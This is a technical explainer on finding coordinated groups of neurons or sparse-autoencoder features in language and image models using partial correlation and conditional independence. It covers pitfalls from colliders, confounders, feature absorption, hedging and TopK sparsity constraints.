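# Detecting coordinated groups of neurons or features in neural networks via conditional dependence

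## What a coordinated group is, and what pairwise correlation misses

An artificial neural network uses many internal variables to turn an input, such as a passage of text, into an output. Each variable takes a numerical value, called its activation, on each input. Interpretability research tries to work out what these variables represent and how the network uses them. Much of this research examines one variable at a time, but a network can also encode information in the joint activity of several variables, in which case examining any one of them reveals little. Statisticians have tools for finding sets of variables that act together, and neuroscientists have adapted many of them to brain recordings. More recently, researchers have begun to apply these tools to artificial networks, including large language models.

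A *coordinated group* is a set of internal variables whose joint activity goes beyond what one would expect from their separate activities and from whatever else the analyst holds fixed. Computing the correlation between every pair of variables and keeping the high-scoring pairs does not reliably find such groups. This method links variables that are related only through a shared cause, and it misses variables whose relation appears only when the analyst accounts for a third.

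### The table of activations

*Unit* covers two kinds of internal variable, neurons and features. A *neuron* is a variable built into the network's design. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, treat a layer of N neurons as an N-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. A network can represent something along a single axis or along a direction that combines several axes, which corresponds to a weighted sum of neurons.

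A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate model that researchers train on a layer's activations to find such directions. It has a dictionary D of directions, usually many more than the layer has neurons. It approximates an activation vector x as a weighted sum zD, where the weights z are non-negative and mostly zero. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes training as minimising the squared error between x and zD plus a penalty that keeps z sparse. Each dictionary entry is an *SAE feature*, and its weight on a given input is the feature's activation. The dictionary in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) holds about 16,000 features, or roughly 128 million pairs.

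Running a network on n inputs and recording the activations of p units gives a table with n rows and p columns. For a language model, a row is usually one token (a word or a fragment of one), and for an image network it is usually one image. Some units in image networks produce a map of values per image, and *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025) reduces each map to a single number.

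The *firing rate* of a unit is the share of rows on which it is active. SAE features tend to have very low firing rates. For example, one of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on the language model Llama 3.1-8B has 32,768 features, of which 64 are active on a typical token, so the average firing rate is about 0.2%.

### Correlation between two columns

The *covariance* of two units is the average, over rows, of the product of their deviations from their means:

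cov(x1, x2) = average of (x1 − mean of x1)(x2 − mean of x2)

Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation r12, which ranges from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the scale of either unit. It is a *marginal* measure, meaning the calculation uses only those two units' columns of the table.

Work on coordinated neurons in artificial networks usually starts with correlation. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) treats each neuron's activations over a token sequence as a time series, builds a matrix of Pearson correlations between every pair of neurons, and trains a probe on the resulting graph to estimate how well the model predicts text. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* builds a similar matrix but keeps only absolute values, so two neurons that rise together look the same as two that move in opposite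 directions.

When features fire rarely, pairwise correlation can miss mutual exclusion even between two of them. If two features each fire on 0.2% of tokens and are independent, they fire together on about four tokens in a million. If they never fire together, the correlation between their on/off records is still only −0.002, and using activation strengths instead cannot move it further from zero. Two features that always fire together have an on/off correlation of +1. A threshold on r will therefore find features that fire together but almost never find a pair that exclude each other.

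### Conditional independence and partial correlation

Suppose that a tenth of the tokens come from French text. Two features each fire on 20% of French tokens, independently of one another, and on nothing else. Each fires on 2% of all tokens, so if they were independent across all tokens, they would fire together on 0.04% of them. They fire together on 0.4%, ten times as often, and their correlation is 0.18 across all tokens but zero among French tokens.

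The two features are *conditionally independent* given the language of the text. In general, units 1 and 2 are conditionally independent given z when

P(x1, x2 | z) = P(x1 | z) × P(x2 | z)

for every value of z. Once z is known, learning x1 adds nothing to what one can say about x2. The definition of a coordinated group extends this to more than two units. A set is coordinated, relative to z, when the joint distribution of its units given z differs from the product of their separate distributions given z. Coordination is thus always relative to a choice of z. The two French features form a coordinated pair if the analyst holds nothing fixed, and do not if the analyst holds language fixed. The definition is also rather loose, since adding a bystander to a linked pair gives a set that still satisfies it. Any practical method needs a further rule for where a group ends.

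For graded activations the most common way to hold something fixed is the *partial correlation*. Regress unit 1 on unit 3, which means finding the best straight-line prediction of unit 1 from unit 3, and keep the residuals, the part that the line fails to predict. Do the same for unit 2. The partial correlation r12.3 is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of residuals. With several conditioning variables, each regression uses all of them at once. With only one, the calculation reduces to a formula in the three pairwise correlations:

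r12.3 = (r12 − r13 r23) / √((1 − r13²)(1 − r23²))

The numerator is the observed correlation between units 1 and 2 minus the value it would have if unit 3 fully accounted for it. The terms under the root are the shares of variance in units 1 and 2 that unit 3 does not explain. Dividing by the root rescales the result to between −1 and 1.

If the units follow a joint normal distribution, two units have a partial correlation of zero exactly when they are conditionally independent. *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics* (Biswas and Shlizerman, 2021) uses this equivalence to draw a graph in which an edge joins two neurons only if they remain dependent given all the others. In its example of five neurons, five of the ten possible pairs have an edge. No edge joins neurons 1 and 5, but a path through neurons 2 and 3 connects them, so they will in general be correlated.

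When activations are not jointly normal, zero partial correlation and conditional independence need not imply each other. If unit 3 affects the other two units nonlinearly, the linear regressions leave part of its effect in both residuals, so the partial correlation can be nonzero even though the two units are conditionally independent given unit 3. Two units can also have zero partial correlation and still depend on each other nonlinearly given unit 3. SAE features are far from normally distributed because they are zero on nearly every token, which is one reason to model their on/off states directly.

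### A false link and a hidden link

Suppose r13 = 0.8, r23 = 0.7 and r12 = 0.56. Units 1 and 2 are strongly correlated, but their partial correlation given unit 3 is zero, because its numerator is 0.56 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0. These correlations can arise when unit 3 drives both of the others and nothing else connects them. Unit 3 is then a *confounder*, a common cause. They can also arise from a chain in which unit 1 drives unit 3 and unit 3 drives unit 2. Zhu, Tay and Zhang (2026), in *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, call the common-cause pattern a fork and note that holding the middle variable fixed removes the association in both a fork and a chain. The partial correlation has correctly removed a false link between units 1 and 2, but it doesn't show which of the two patterns produced that link.

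This works only if unit 3, or something close to it, is in the table. If the analyst never recorded it, the estimate stays at 0.56. If the analyst recorded a noisy stand-in that correlates at 0.9 with the real driver, the partial correlation is 0.20, which in a large dataset would look like a modest direct link. *Connectivity Inference from Neural Recording Data* (Magrans de Abril, Yoshimoto and Doya, 2017) lists unrecorded neurons and unknown external inputs among the causes of spurious connections in brain recordings. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every neuron, but the topic or language of a text is still missing from the table unless someone adds it.

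Now suppose r12 = 0 and r13 = r23 = 0.6. The formula gives a partial correlation of −0.36 / 0.64, or about −0.56. A search by pairwise correlation would drop units 1 and 2 as unrelated, but they have a strong negative relation conditional on unit 3.

It is tempting to call this a discovery, and it may be one. At least two quite different arrangements produce exactly these correlations (every unit has variance 1, and the noise terms are independent):

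- *A real link.* Unit 3 drives unit 1 with weight 0.6 and unit 2 with weight 0.94, and unit 1 suppresses unit 2 with weight −0.56. The shared driver pushes units 1 and 2 together, the suppression pushes them apart, and the two effects cancel in r12. Holding unit 3 fixed uncovers the suppression.
- *A common effect.* Units 1 and 2 are independent, and unit 3 is 0.6 times unit 1 plus 0.6 times unit 2 plus noise. If unit 3 is high and unit 1 is low, unit 2 was probably high. Holding unit 3 fixed creates a trade-off between two units that have no connection at all.

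A common effect of this kind is called a *collider*. In an example from the epidemiological paper *Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk*, smoking and preeclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy, can both lead to kidney disease. In a study of only women with kidney disease, those who never smoked would be more likely to have had preeclampsia, even if smoking had no effect on it. Neuroscientists call this Berkson's paradox. *Discordant attributes of structural and functional brain connectivity* notes that it can induce a spurious connection that ordinary correlation would not show. *Increasing robustness of pairwise methods for effective connectivity in magnetic resonance imaging* warns of spurious negative values, though it still calls partial correlation the state of the art for brain connectivity. The false link is negative when both causes change the common effect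 in the same direction, and positive when one raises it and the other lowers it.

*A Theoretical Investigation of the Relationship between Structural Equation Modeling and Partial Correlation* (Marrelec and Benali, 2009) derives the general rule for linear systems with normal noise. The system's structure forces the partial correlation of two variables, given all the others, to be zero if and only if neither acts on the other and they do not jointly act on any third variable. A zero is therefore fairly good evidence that no direct link exists, although it can also arise when several effects cancel, which Marrelec and Benali consider unlikely unless some constraint ties the coefficients together. A nonzero value is weaker evidence that a direct link exists, because holding a common effect fixed can also make two variables dependent. The pair then counts as coordinated relative to the variables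 held fixed, but the analyst may have created the dependence by the choice of those variables.

Conditioning on more variables removes more confounders, but it can also greatly strengthen the dependence a collider creates. If unit 3 is the sum of 100 independent units of equal variance, holding it fixed gives any two of those units a partial correlation of only −0.01. If the analyst also holds the other 98 fixed, as methods that condition on everything do, the sum of the remaining two is fixed as well, and their partial correlation is −1.

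Correlations alone cannot separate the real link from the common effect, because the two arrangements have identical correlation matrices. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* makes the same point about observational data in general and concludes that the choice of what to adjust for has to rest on knowledge from outside the data. A neural network's architecture provides some of that knowledge. Within a single forward pass, activity in a later layer cannot cause activity in an earlier one. A unit can therefore be a common effect of two units in earlier layers but not their driver, and it can drive two units in later layers but not be their common effect. Units in the same layer do not act on each other while that layer is computed, so a "direct" link between them reflects something else, such as a shared source that the analyst has not held fixed or a common effect in a later layer that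 the analyst has held fixed.

Some researchers use ordinary and partial correlation together. *Distributed network flows generate localized category selectivity in human visual cortex* uses one such method, combinedFC. Sanchez-Romero and Cole developed the method, which improved precision on simulated networks. A simple version of the idea is to distrust any link that appears only after conditioning. That seems a sensible default because exact cancellation is a coincidence and colliders are common, but it would discard the suppression in the example above along with the artefact.

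### Three questions that need different methods

Someone who asks which units act together may have any of three questions in mind.

- *Which units are directly linked?* The aim is to find pairs that stay dependent when one holds the other recorded units fixed. For graded activations the methods are partial correlation, which one usually computes for all pairs at once from the inverse of the covariance matrix, and regression of each unit on all the others. For on/off activity the counterpart is the Ising model, which gives each pair of units a coupling of its own.
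- *Which units share a driver?* Here the shared variation is the object of the search, and removing it would defeat the purpose. Pairwise correlation followed by clustering serves, as does factor analysis, which explains many columns by a few unobserved variables. When the units fall into two sets, such as two layers, sparse canonical correlation analysis looks for a few units in each set whose weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible.
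- *Which units carry information only jointly?* This calls for measures of higher-order dependence, which compare what a whole set reveals with what its parts reveal. They are needed where even partial correlations are all zero, as when one unit is on exactly if an odd number of two others are.

The answers can conflict on the same data. In the false-link example, units 1 and 2 share a driver but have no direct link, so they belong on a list of units with a common source but not on a list of direct links. In *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates*, Peterson, Sanchez-Romero and colleagues (2025) explain that pairwise correlation measures all the activity two brain regions share, by any route, while partial correlation measures only the shared activity that other regions do not account for. They recommend pairwise correlation when the goal is to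 measure the total. By that standard, a correlation graph may be adequate for predicting a language model's performance and still be a poor map of which neurons have direct links.

Partial correlations also tend to be smaller than ordinary correlations. *An Efficient and Reliable Statistical Method for Estimating Functional Connectivity* compared the two measures on 232 brain regions, averaging over 515 people. Ordinary correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.83 and partial correlations from −0.03 to 0.18. Part of this difference comes from a penalty in the estimation method, so it overstates the effect of conditioning alone. Marrelec and Benali nonetheless report the same tendency, with few exceptions, and note that small values are harder to tell from zero. A cut-off that suits ordinary correlations will therefore discard nearly every partial correlation.

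### Concepts that span many units

Relations between units would matter less if each unit stood for one thing, because an interpretability researcher could then label units one at a time. There is fair evidence that this often fails. Bhalla and colleagues studied how SAE features in Llama 3.1-8B respond to concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, colour and calendar years. In most of their SAEs, some features tracked the last digit of the year, and so fired again every ten years, while others tracked the decade, but no single feature represented the year. Someone who inspected only the last-digit features would see numbers recurring at intervals of ten and might well mislabel those features. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the same spreading of a concept across features explains why changing a single feature often has weak or erratic effects on a model's behaviour. This is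 plausible, but they offer it as an interpretation of earlier results and did not test it separately.

They also compared similarity measures on nine features, three for each of three concepts (colours, days of the week and temperature), to see which measures would sort the features back into their groups. Pearson correlation of activation strengths failed, while Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (the probability that one feature fires given that another does) succeeded. But conditional co-activation is a marginal measure, since it considers two features and ignores the rest. The comparison is therefore evidence against using Pearson correlation for sparse features, but only weak evidence that conditioning on other units helped. Nine features, chosen in advance as the best for their concepts, are also too few to settle the question.

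Klindt and colleagues scored how interpretable a neuron is by how similar the five images that activate it most are to one another. They then summed the activity of every pair of neurons in one layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and scored the sums the same way. Most sums scored worse than the better of the two neurons, but a good fraction scored higher. Correlated pairs tended to gain slightly more, but some uncorrelated pairs produced a very interpretable sum, and a search by correlation would have missed them. Klindt and colleagues call the gain "synergy". It measures how similar images look, which is not the same as synergy in information theory, and a sum can be easy to interpret without any statistical dependence between its parts.

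## Choosing the units, the inputs and the variables to hold fixed

Before estimating links between units, an analyst must choose which units form the columns of the activation table, which inputs form its rows, and which variables to hold fixed. Each choice can create or erase dependence between two units, and so affect which links the analyst finds.

### Neurons or SAE features

Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each token separately. The *residual stream* is the running sum of the outputs of these blocks. Interpretability researchers have tended to prefer SAE features to MLP neurons because they think the neurons' roles are too entangled for small sets of neurons to explain much.

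Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested that view on Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for *circuits*, small sets of units that account for a behaviour, in this case subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They measured how much of the preference for the correct verb survived when they set every unit outside a candidate circuit to its average activation, and again when they did this to the circuit's units instead. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests, which put neurons on a par with SAE features. Earlier comparisons had used the outputs of the MLP block as neurons, which gives circuits about 100 times larger than using the activations inside the block. A better method of scoring each unit's contribution removed the remaining difference between neurons and SAE features.

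This removes one reason for avoiding neurons, but it doesn't show that links between neurons are easy to interpret. The benchmark has four sentence templates, each with 300 training pairs and 40 test pairs. It measures effects on the output rather than dependence between units.

Neurons have the practical advantage of being the same for every analyst, whereas SAE features change from one training run to the next. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compared SAEs trained from different random seeds by transferring a graph of feature influences from one to the other. Matching features one to one reproduced only 22% of the reference graph (by squared norm), and matching each feature to a combination of features raised this to 57%. Bhalla and colleagues likewise found only weak alignment between the individual features of different SAEs, but strong alignment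 when they compared only inputs about one concept, such as days of the week. A link between two features may therefore vanish in another SAE trained on the same model, and a group of features may be more stable than any one pair.

### Dependence that the dictionary creates

SAE training favours sparse codes, which can stop a feature from firing on inputs where it should. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this *absorption* in *A is for Absorption*. They demonstrated it with a small SAE on artificial data, in which a general concept was present in 25% of inputs and a specific concept in 5%, always together with the general one. The SAE learned a specific feature whose direction included the general concept, and a general feature that fired only when the specific one did not. This reconstructs the data as well as a separate feature for each concept would, but needs only one active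 feature instead of two when both concepts are present.

At those rates the two concepts have a correlation of +0.40, but the two features never fire together, so their on/off correlation is −0.11. The dictionary has reversed the sign of the dependence, and conditioning on other features will not restore the original sign.

The same thing happens in SAEs for real models. In one for Gemma 2 2B, a feature for tokens that start with S did not fire on "short", but a feature for that word did. When Chanin and colleagues removed the starts-with-S component from the "short" feature, the feature lost its effect on how the model spelled the word. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. All of these measurements concern first letters, where the hierarchy is unusually clean, so they are weak evidence of how common absorption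 is for other concepts. For first letters, the measured rates are probably too low, since the metric counts only cases where the general feature does not fire at all and one other feature dominates.

Absorption also makes negative links harder to interpret. Bhalla and colleagues take strong negative couplings as a sign that features divide up a continuous concept, each covering part of its range, but absorption also produces such couplings, for a different reason. Comparing the two features' directions helps a little, because an absorbing feature contains some of the general feature's direction, but the overlap can be small. The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the starts-with-S direction and compensated by firing about five times as strongly.

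A dictionary that is too narrow distorts dependence in another way. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single feature on data containing two concepts. When the concepts were independent, the feature represented only one of them. When the second concept occurred only alongside the first, the feature became a mixture, with about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. When the concepts were negatively correlated, the mixture included the second with a negative sign. This mixing, called *hedging*, occurs because representing two correlated concepts imperfectly can give a lower average error than representing one of them perfectly.

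One experiment measured hedging in SAEs for language models by adding 64 features to a trained SAE, continuing training, and checking whether the old features moved more along the new features' directions than along random ones. Such movement implies the old features had contained part of what the new ones took over. Hedging fell steeply as width rose from 128 to 65,536 features, but it did not reach zero in any SAE.

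Suppose feature A partly encodes concept B, and B has no feature of its own. Any other feature that depends on B will then show a link to A. The analyst cannot remove this link by holding B fixed, because B is not among the measured variables.

Absorption gets worse as the dictionary gets wider and hedging gets worse as it gets narrower, so no width avoids both. *Matryoshka* SAEs reduce absorption by requiring nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own, but the narrow inner portions show more hedging. Comparing links across two widths seems sensible. A negative link that appears only in the wider dictionary may come from absorption, and a positive link that is weaker in the wider one may have come from hedging.

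Strong dependence between concepts can prevent an SAE from learning them. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) found that, on artificial data, SAEs clearly recovered the true features only when the features' co-occurrence stayed below a threshold. SAEs may therefore be worst at representing the groups of most interest.

The encoder also affects which features fire together. The SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) picks the best-matching feature, subtracts its contribution, and then looks for the best match to what remains, so similar features seldom fire together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) built graphs of which features fire together on images and usually got an empty or tiny graph for this design. Such an empty graph reflects how the encoder works, so it is poor evidence that the network's concepts are unrelated.

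### The fixed budget of a TopK dictionary

Many SAEs enforce sparsity with a fixed count. As *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) sets out, a TopK SAE computes a non-negative activation for every feature, keeps the k largest on each input and sets the rest to zero. Unless fewer than k are positive, exactly k features are on. Let c be the number of features, and let s_i be 1 when feature i is on and 0 otherwise. On every row of the table,

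s_1 + s_2 + … + s_c = k

The c indicators add up to a constant, and the covariance of any variable with a constant is zero, so the covariances of s_i with all c indicators, including itself, add up to zero. Every row of the covariance matrix therefore sums to zero, which makes the matrix *singular*. A singular matrix has no inverse, so methods that compute partial correlations from the inverse fail. Equivalently, the other c − 1 indicators predict s_i exactly, which leaves no residual to correlate.

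Now suppose the features are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them would not change their joint distribution. They share one variance v and one covariance u, with v + (c − 1)u = 0, so every pair has correlation

u / v = −1/(c − 1)

With 32,768 features this is about −0.00003, which is negligible, but conditioning can magnify it. If the analyst keeps m of the c features and conditions each pair on the other m − 2, the partial correlation is −1/(c − m + 1). Keeping 1,000 features still gives −0.00003, but leaving out only nine gives −0.1.

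The effect of omitting features depends on how much those features vary. Because real features differ enormously in firing rate, a filter can drop most of a dictionary and still keep nearly all of the activity. Suppose the remaining features account for 63 of the 64 features active on an average token. Two of them that each fire on 10% of tokens would have a partial correlation of about −0.08, even if they were linked only by competition for the 64 places.

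The constraint also conflicts with on/off graphical models such as the Ising model, which give every on/off pattern a positive probability. Under TopK, only patterns with exactly k features on can occur. The usual theorem equating a missing edge with conditional independence assumes that every pattern has positive probability, so it no longer applies. The couplings also become ambiguous, because k(k − 1)/2 pairs are on together in every row, so adding the same constant to every coupling leaves the relative probabilities of the possible patterns unchanged. In a model of the whole dictionary, the data can therefore determine some comparisons between couplings but not the sign of any one coupling, which depends on the penalty or the fitting method.

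A search can still find groups despite this. Bhalla and colleagues fitted Ising models to TopK codes on artificial data, using dictionaries of 512 features. When k was between about 8 and 16, the couplings formed clean blocks that matched the concepts built into the data. The relative pattern of couplings can survive even where their signs are doubtful. Analysts can also use activation strengths, whose sum is not fixed, although each input can still activate only k features.

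*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes the budget by keeping the Bk largest activations across a batch of B inputs, so one input can have more than k active features and another fewer. After training, the SAE switches to a single global threshold, so an input's activations no longer depend on the rest of the batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Then no sum is constant, the covariance matrix is not singular by construction, and the budget rules out no pattern. Analysts should check that their code records activations with the threshold, because the batch rule used in training makes the rows in a batch depend on each other.

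BatchTopK does leave one shared influence, the complexity of the input. It allocates more features to complex inputs than to simple ones, so otherwise unrelated features may fire together on complex inputs. Holding the number of active features fixed would remove this effect but bring back the fixed sum. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso also measured more hedging in BatchTopK SAEs than in SAEs trained with an ordinary sparsity penalty.

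### Which units to hold fixed

When two units are in the same layer, units in earlier layers and properties of the input are good candidates for conditioning. Units in later layers are poor candidates because they can be colliders, so pooling every layer into one table and conditioning on everything is a bad default. When the two units are in different layers, the choice also depends on whether the aim is to find direct links or to measure total influence. Holding the layers between them fixed is appropriate for finding direct links, but it removes the indirect routes that contribute to total influence. Layers after the later unit should be left out for either aim.

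Holding another unit in the same layer fixed can also create dependence between two units. Suppose one neuron responds to both legal vocabulary and negation. It shares a source with the legal unit and with the negation unit, though neither acts on it. Holding this neuron fixed makes the two units dependent, just as holding a collider fixed would. Neurons that respond to several concepts make this risk common, and hedging exposes SAE features to it too.

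The conditioning set has to be a coarse summary of the input, such as the topic of a text. A forward pass is deterministic, so conditioning on the full input, or on the whole of the earlier computation, fixes the activations and leaves no variation to study.

Sparse regression alone does not reliably separate causal relations from spurious correlations. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used it to link SAE features in GPT-2 small over 8,551 sentences, and the resulting circuits contained both.

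### Topic, position and token identity

Bhalla and colleagues note that topic is a hidden variable that can make two features correlate. Their Ising model conditions on the other features rather than on a topic label, so it removes the influence of topic only to the extent that some recorded features track it.

A more direct remedy is to add the label to the table, with one indicator column per category, and compute the partial correlation given these columns. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) applies this method to properties of datasets and layers. With a single set of categories, the method is equivalent to subtracting each unit's mean within each category before computing the correlation. For the two features in the earlier example that fire only on French text, subtracting the French and non-French means reduces their correlation from 0.18 to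 zero. Ranges of token position can also serve as categories.

Token identity is harder to hold fixed because it has so many categories. If a token appears only once in the data, its activation equals the mean for that token, so its residual is zero and it contributes nothing. Holding token identity fixed also removes any link that consists of two units responding to the same words, which may be the link of interest. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a useful way to compare overlapping variables, which is to predict a model's representations from word identity and grammatical category together, then leave out each in turn. If leaving out grammatical category does not increase the error, grammatical category adds nothing beyond word identity. An analyst could use the same comparison to decide whether topic labels are still needed once token identity is included.

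Subtracting each topic's mean activity removes only shifts in average activity between topics. Two features might fire together in computer code and exclude each other in prose, and a single adjusted correlation would average the two relationships. Estimating links separately for each topic is better if there is enough data.

Analysts can also fix these variables through the inputs they choose. To study temperature, Bhalla and colleagues used 150 prompts from one template in which only the stated temperature varied, and recorded activations at the last token of each. This controls topic and wording well, but the links found may not hold outside the template. Selecting inputs by the model's output is riskier. Keeping only toxic responses, for example, conditions on a common effect of many units and can create links among them.

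In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) give an early example of how adjusting for topic can change a result. They asked whether a few parts of a language model are responsible for toxic output. Some topics attract more toxic language than others, so a part that only responds to one of those topics can appear responsible. They ran two small models, Bloomz 1B7 and Phi-3-mini, on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, had GPT-4 label the responses, and sorted the prompts into three topic clusters. They then reweighted the data to balance topic and estimated how much of the prompt's effect on toxicity passed through each MLP. After the adjustment, the estimated effects were spread more evenly across MLPs, especially in Bloomz, so toxicity looked less localized.

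The direction of the result is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Fotouhi and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. Their units were whole MLPs, 25 in one model and 33 in the other, so the result does not show how toxicity is spread over neurons. Toxicity varied little between clusters, from 6.6% to 8.7% in Bloomz and from 4.8% to 5.9% in Phi-3-mini, so these particular labels could cause only limited confounding. The researchers did not disable the identified units to see whether toxicity falls, an obvious test that they left for future work. Because a prompt determines the activations, the weights they used could become extreme, a risk they reduced by compressing prompts and activations to 25 dimensions each.

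Later work also looks for localized behaviour. *CausalDetox* (2026) selects a minimal set of attention heads, the parallel components of an attention block, by estimating from observational data how necessary and sufficient each head is for toxic output. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examines a claim that a small set of neurons drives false statements. It adds a check on whether the same neurons appear across tasks or datasets, and concludes that its results refine the claim rather than refute it. Neither paper settles whether the topic result holds, because the first studies different components and the second a different behaviour. The overlap check is still useful for groups, because a group that exists only because of topic should tend to change when the mix of topics changes.

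### Tokens, sequences and lags

A row can be a token or a whole text. With one row per token, a link means that two units are active at the same place. With one row per text, it means that they are active somewhere in the same text, which gives topic much more influence. Suppose each text is 100 tokens long and in one language. Nearly every French text then contains both of the French features from earlier, and no other text contains either, so their presence in a text correlates at almost 1, compared with 0.18 across tokens. Text rows therefore suit questions about shared themes but are poor for finding direct links. With token rows, neighbouring tokens resemble each other, so the table has fewer independent samples than rows.

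Correlation between a unit's values on neighbouring tokens can also create links between units on the same token. Suppose two units each have variance 1. Unit 1 has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value one token earlier, and unit 2 equals 0.5 times that earlier value plus independent noise. The two units then have a correlation of 0.45 on the same token, although unit 2 depends only on unit 1's previous value. Adding that previous value to the conditioning set reduces the partial correlation to zero.

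Standard SAEs do not model this structure. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that training a BatchTopK SAE implicitly assumes that the codes for different samples are drawn independently. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* instead lets each feature have its own timescale.

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, go further and estimate links between features within and across tokens together. Their model for feature i at token t is

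z_i(t) = Σ B_ij(τ) z_j(t − τ) + Σ M_ij z_j(t) + noise

where B_ij(τ) is the effect of feature j from τ tokens earlier and M_ij is its effect on the same token. The first sum runs over features and lags, the second over features. The observed activations are a linear mixture of the features. Song and colleagues prove that the data can determine individual features, up to order and scale, only under fairly strong conditions. The noise must be independent over time and non-normal for all but at most one feature, the process must be stable, and the same-token links must be sparse with a restricted pattern.

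They defend the linear form as a tractable approximation. It is a considerable simplification for a transformer, where the earlier tokens that matter depend on the input through attention, so there may be no fixed set of lags that applies to every input. A lagged link between two features of the same layer may also predict well, but it cannot be a direct effect, because the residual stream after that layer at one token can affect later tokens only through later layers.

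### On/off records and firing-rate filters

SAE features have a natural off state at zero, so Bhalla and colleagues count a feature as on whenever its activation is positive. This stops a few very strong activations from dominating, but it discards information about strength. For example, if the same two features fire for every day of the week and only their strengths differ between days, the on/off values show that the features fire together but can't distinguish the days. The on/off values also treat a barely positive activation the same as a strong one. To address this in a separate analysis on artificial data, they ignored the weakest tenth of each feature's nonzero activations.

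The boundary between on and off is somewhat arbitrary. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* transferred the part of a graph that involved one SAE's selected features to an SAE trained from another seed. This reproduced 85% of that part when all of the second SAE's features were available, but 47% when only its selected features were. Evidently, much of what one SAE captures with selected features is captured by unselected features in another. The problem is worse for neurons, because an inactive neuron in models such as Llama 3 usually has a small nonzero value, so the analyst has to choose the cut-off.

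Rare features give unreliable estimates, and most analyses drop them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* discards features active on fewer than 20 of 500,000 samples. This threshold is low but workable for finding features that fire together. Two independent features that each fire on 20 samples would coincide about 0.0008 times on average, so even a few joint firings are informative. The threshold is far too low for finding features that exclude each other, because independent features this rare would also almost never fire together. Both features would have to fire on about 0.3% of samples before even five joint firings were expected by chance.

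A filter can also remove variables that the analyst might need to hold fixed. In a case of absorption, if the filter drops the specific feature, the analyst can no longer explain why the general feature fails to fire where the specific one does. Features that fire almost everywhere fire together with every other feature and carry little information about any one concept, so an upper limit on firing rate is also worth considering.

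| Choice | Reason for it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | No extra training, and the same units for every analyst | Many respond to several concepts, and they have no natural off state |
| SAE features | Sparse, with a natural off state | Absorption, hedging and variation between training runs |
| TopK codes | Exact control of sparsity | Singular on/off covariance and doubtful signs of couplings |
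| BatchTopK codes with a fixed threshold | No fixed sum on each input | Input complexity becomes a shared influence |
| Conditioning on later layers | None when looking for direct links | Colliders create false links |
| Removing topic means | Removes a common confounder | Depends on the labels and can hide links that differ by topic |
| Fixing token identity | Removes links due to shared words | Discards rare tokens and genuine links based on words |
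| One row per text | Captures shared themes | Topic dominates |
| Adding earlier tokens | Separates lagged from same-token links | Many more parameters and strong assumptions |
| On/off records | Limits the influence of extreme activations | Loses strength and depends on the cut-off |
| Dropping rare features | More reliable estimates | Removes possible confounders and can tighten the TopK constraint |

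## Estimating partial correlations among many units

### The precision matrix

A single matrix inversion gives the partial correlation of every pair of units, each conditional on all the other units in the table. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of p units. Its inverse, Ω = Σ⁻¹, is the *precision matrix*, and the partial correlation of units i and j given the rest is

−Ωij / √(Ωii Ωjj)

The formula follows from regressing units i and j on all the others. By a standard identity for block matrices, the 2 × 2 covariance matrix of the two sets of residuals is the inverse of the 2 × 2 block of Ω for units i and j. Inverting a 2 × 2 matrix swaps the diagonal entries, reverses the sign of the off-diagonal entries and divides everything by the determinant, here d = Ωii Ωjj − Ωij². The residuals therefore have variances Ωjj/d and Ωii/d and covariance −Ωij/d. Dividing the covariance by the square root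 of the product of the variances cancels d and gives the formula.

In the earlier example of a false link, unit 3 accounts for all of the correlation between units 1 and 2. The diagonal of Ω is 2.78, 1.96 and 3.74, and the results for the pairs are as follows.

| Pair | Correlation | Entry of Ω | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.80 | −2.22 | 0.69 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.70 | −1.37 | 0.51 |

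Unless the units are jointly normal (Gaussian), such a zero does not guarantee conditional independence. Suppose the residuals of units 1 and 2, meaning the parts that unit 3 does not explain, are both zero on 90% of tokens and both nonzero on the other 10%. When they are nonzero, their signs vary independently of each other and of unit 3. The residuals are uncorrelated, so the entry of Ω is still zero. But whenever unit 1's residual is nonzero, unit 2's is too, so the two units depend on each other. Sparse features could easily behave like this.

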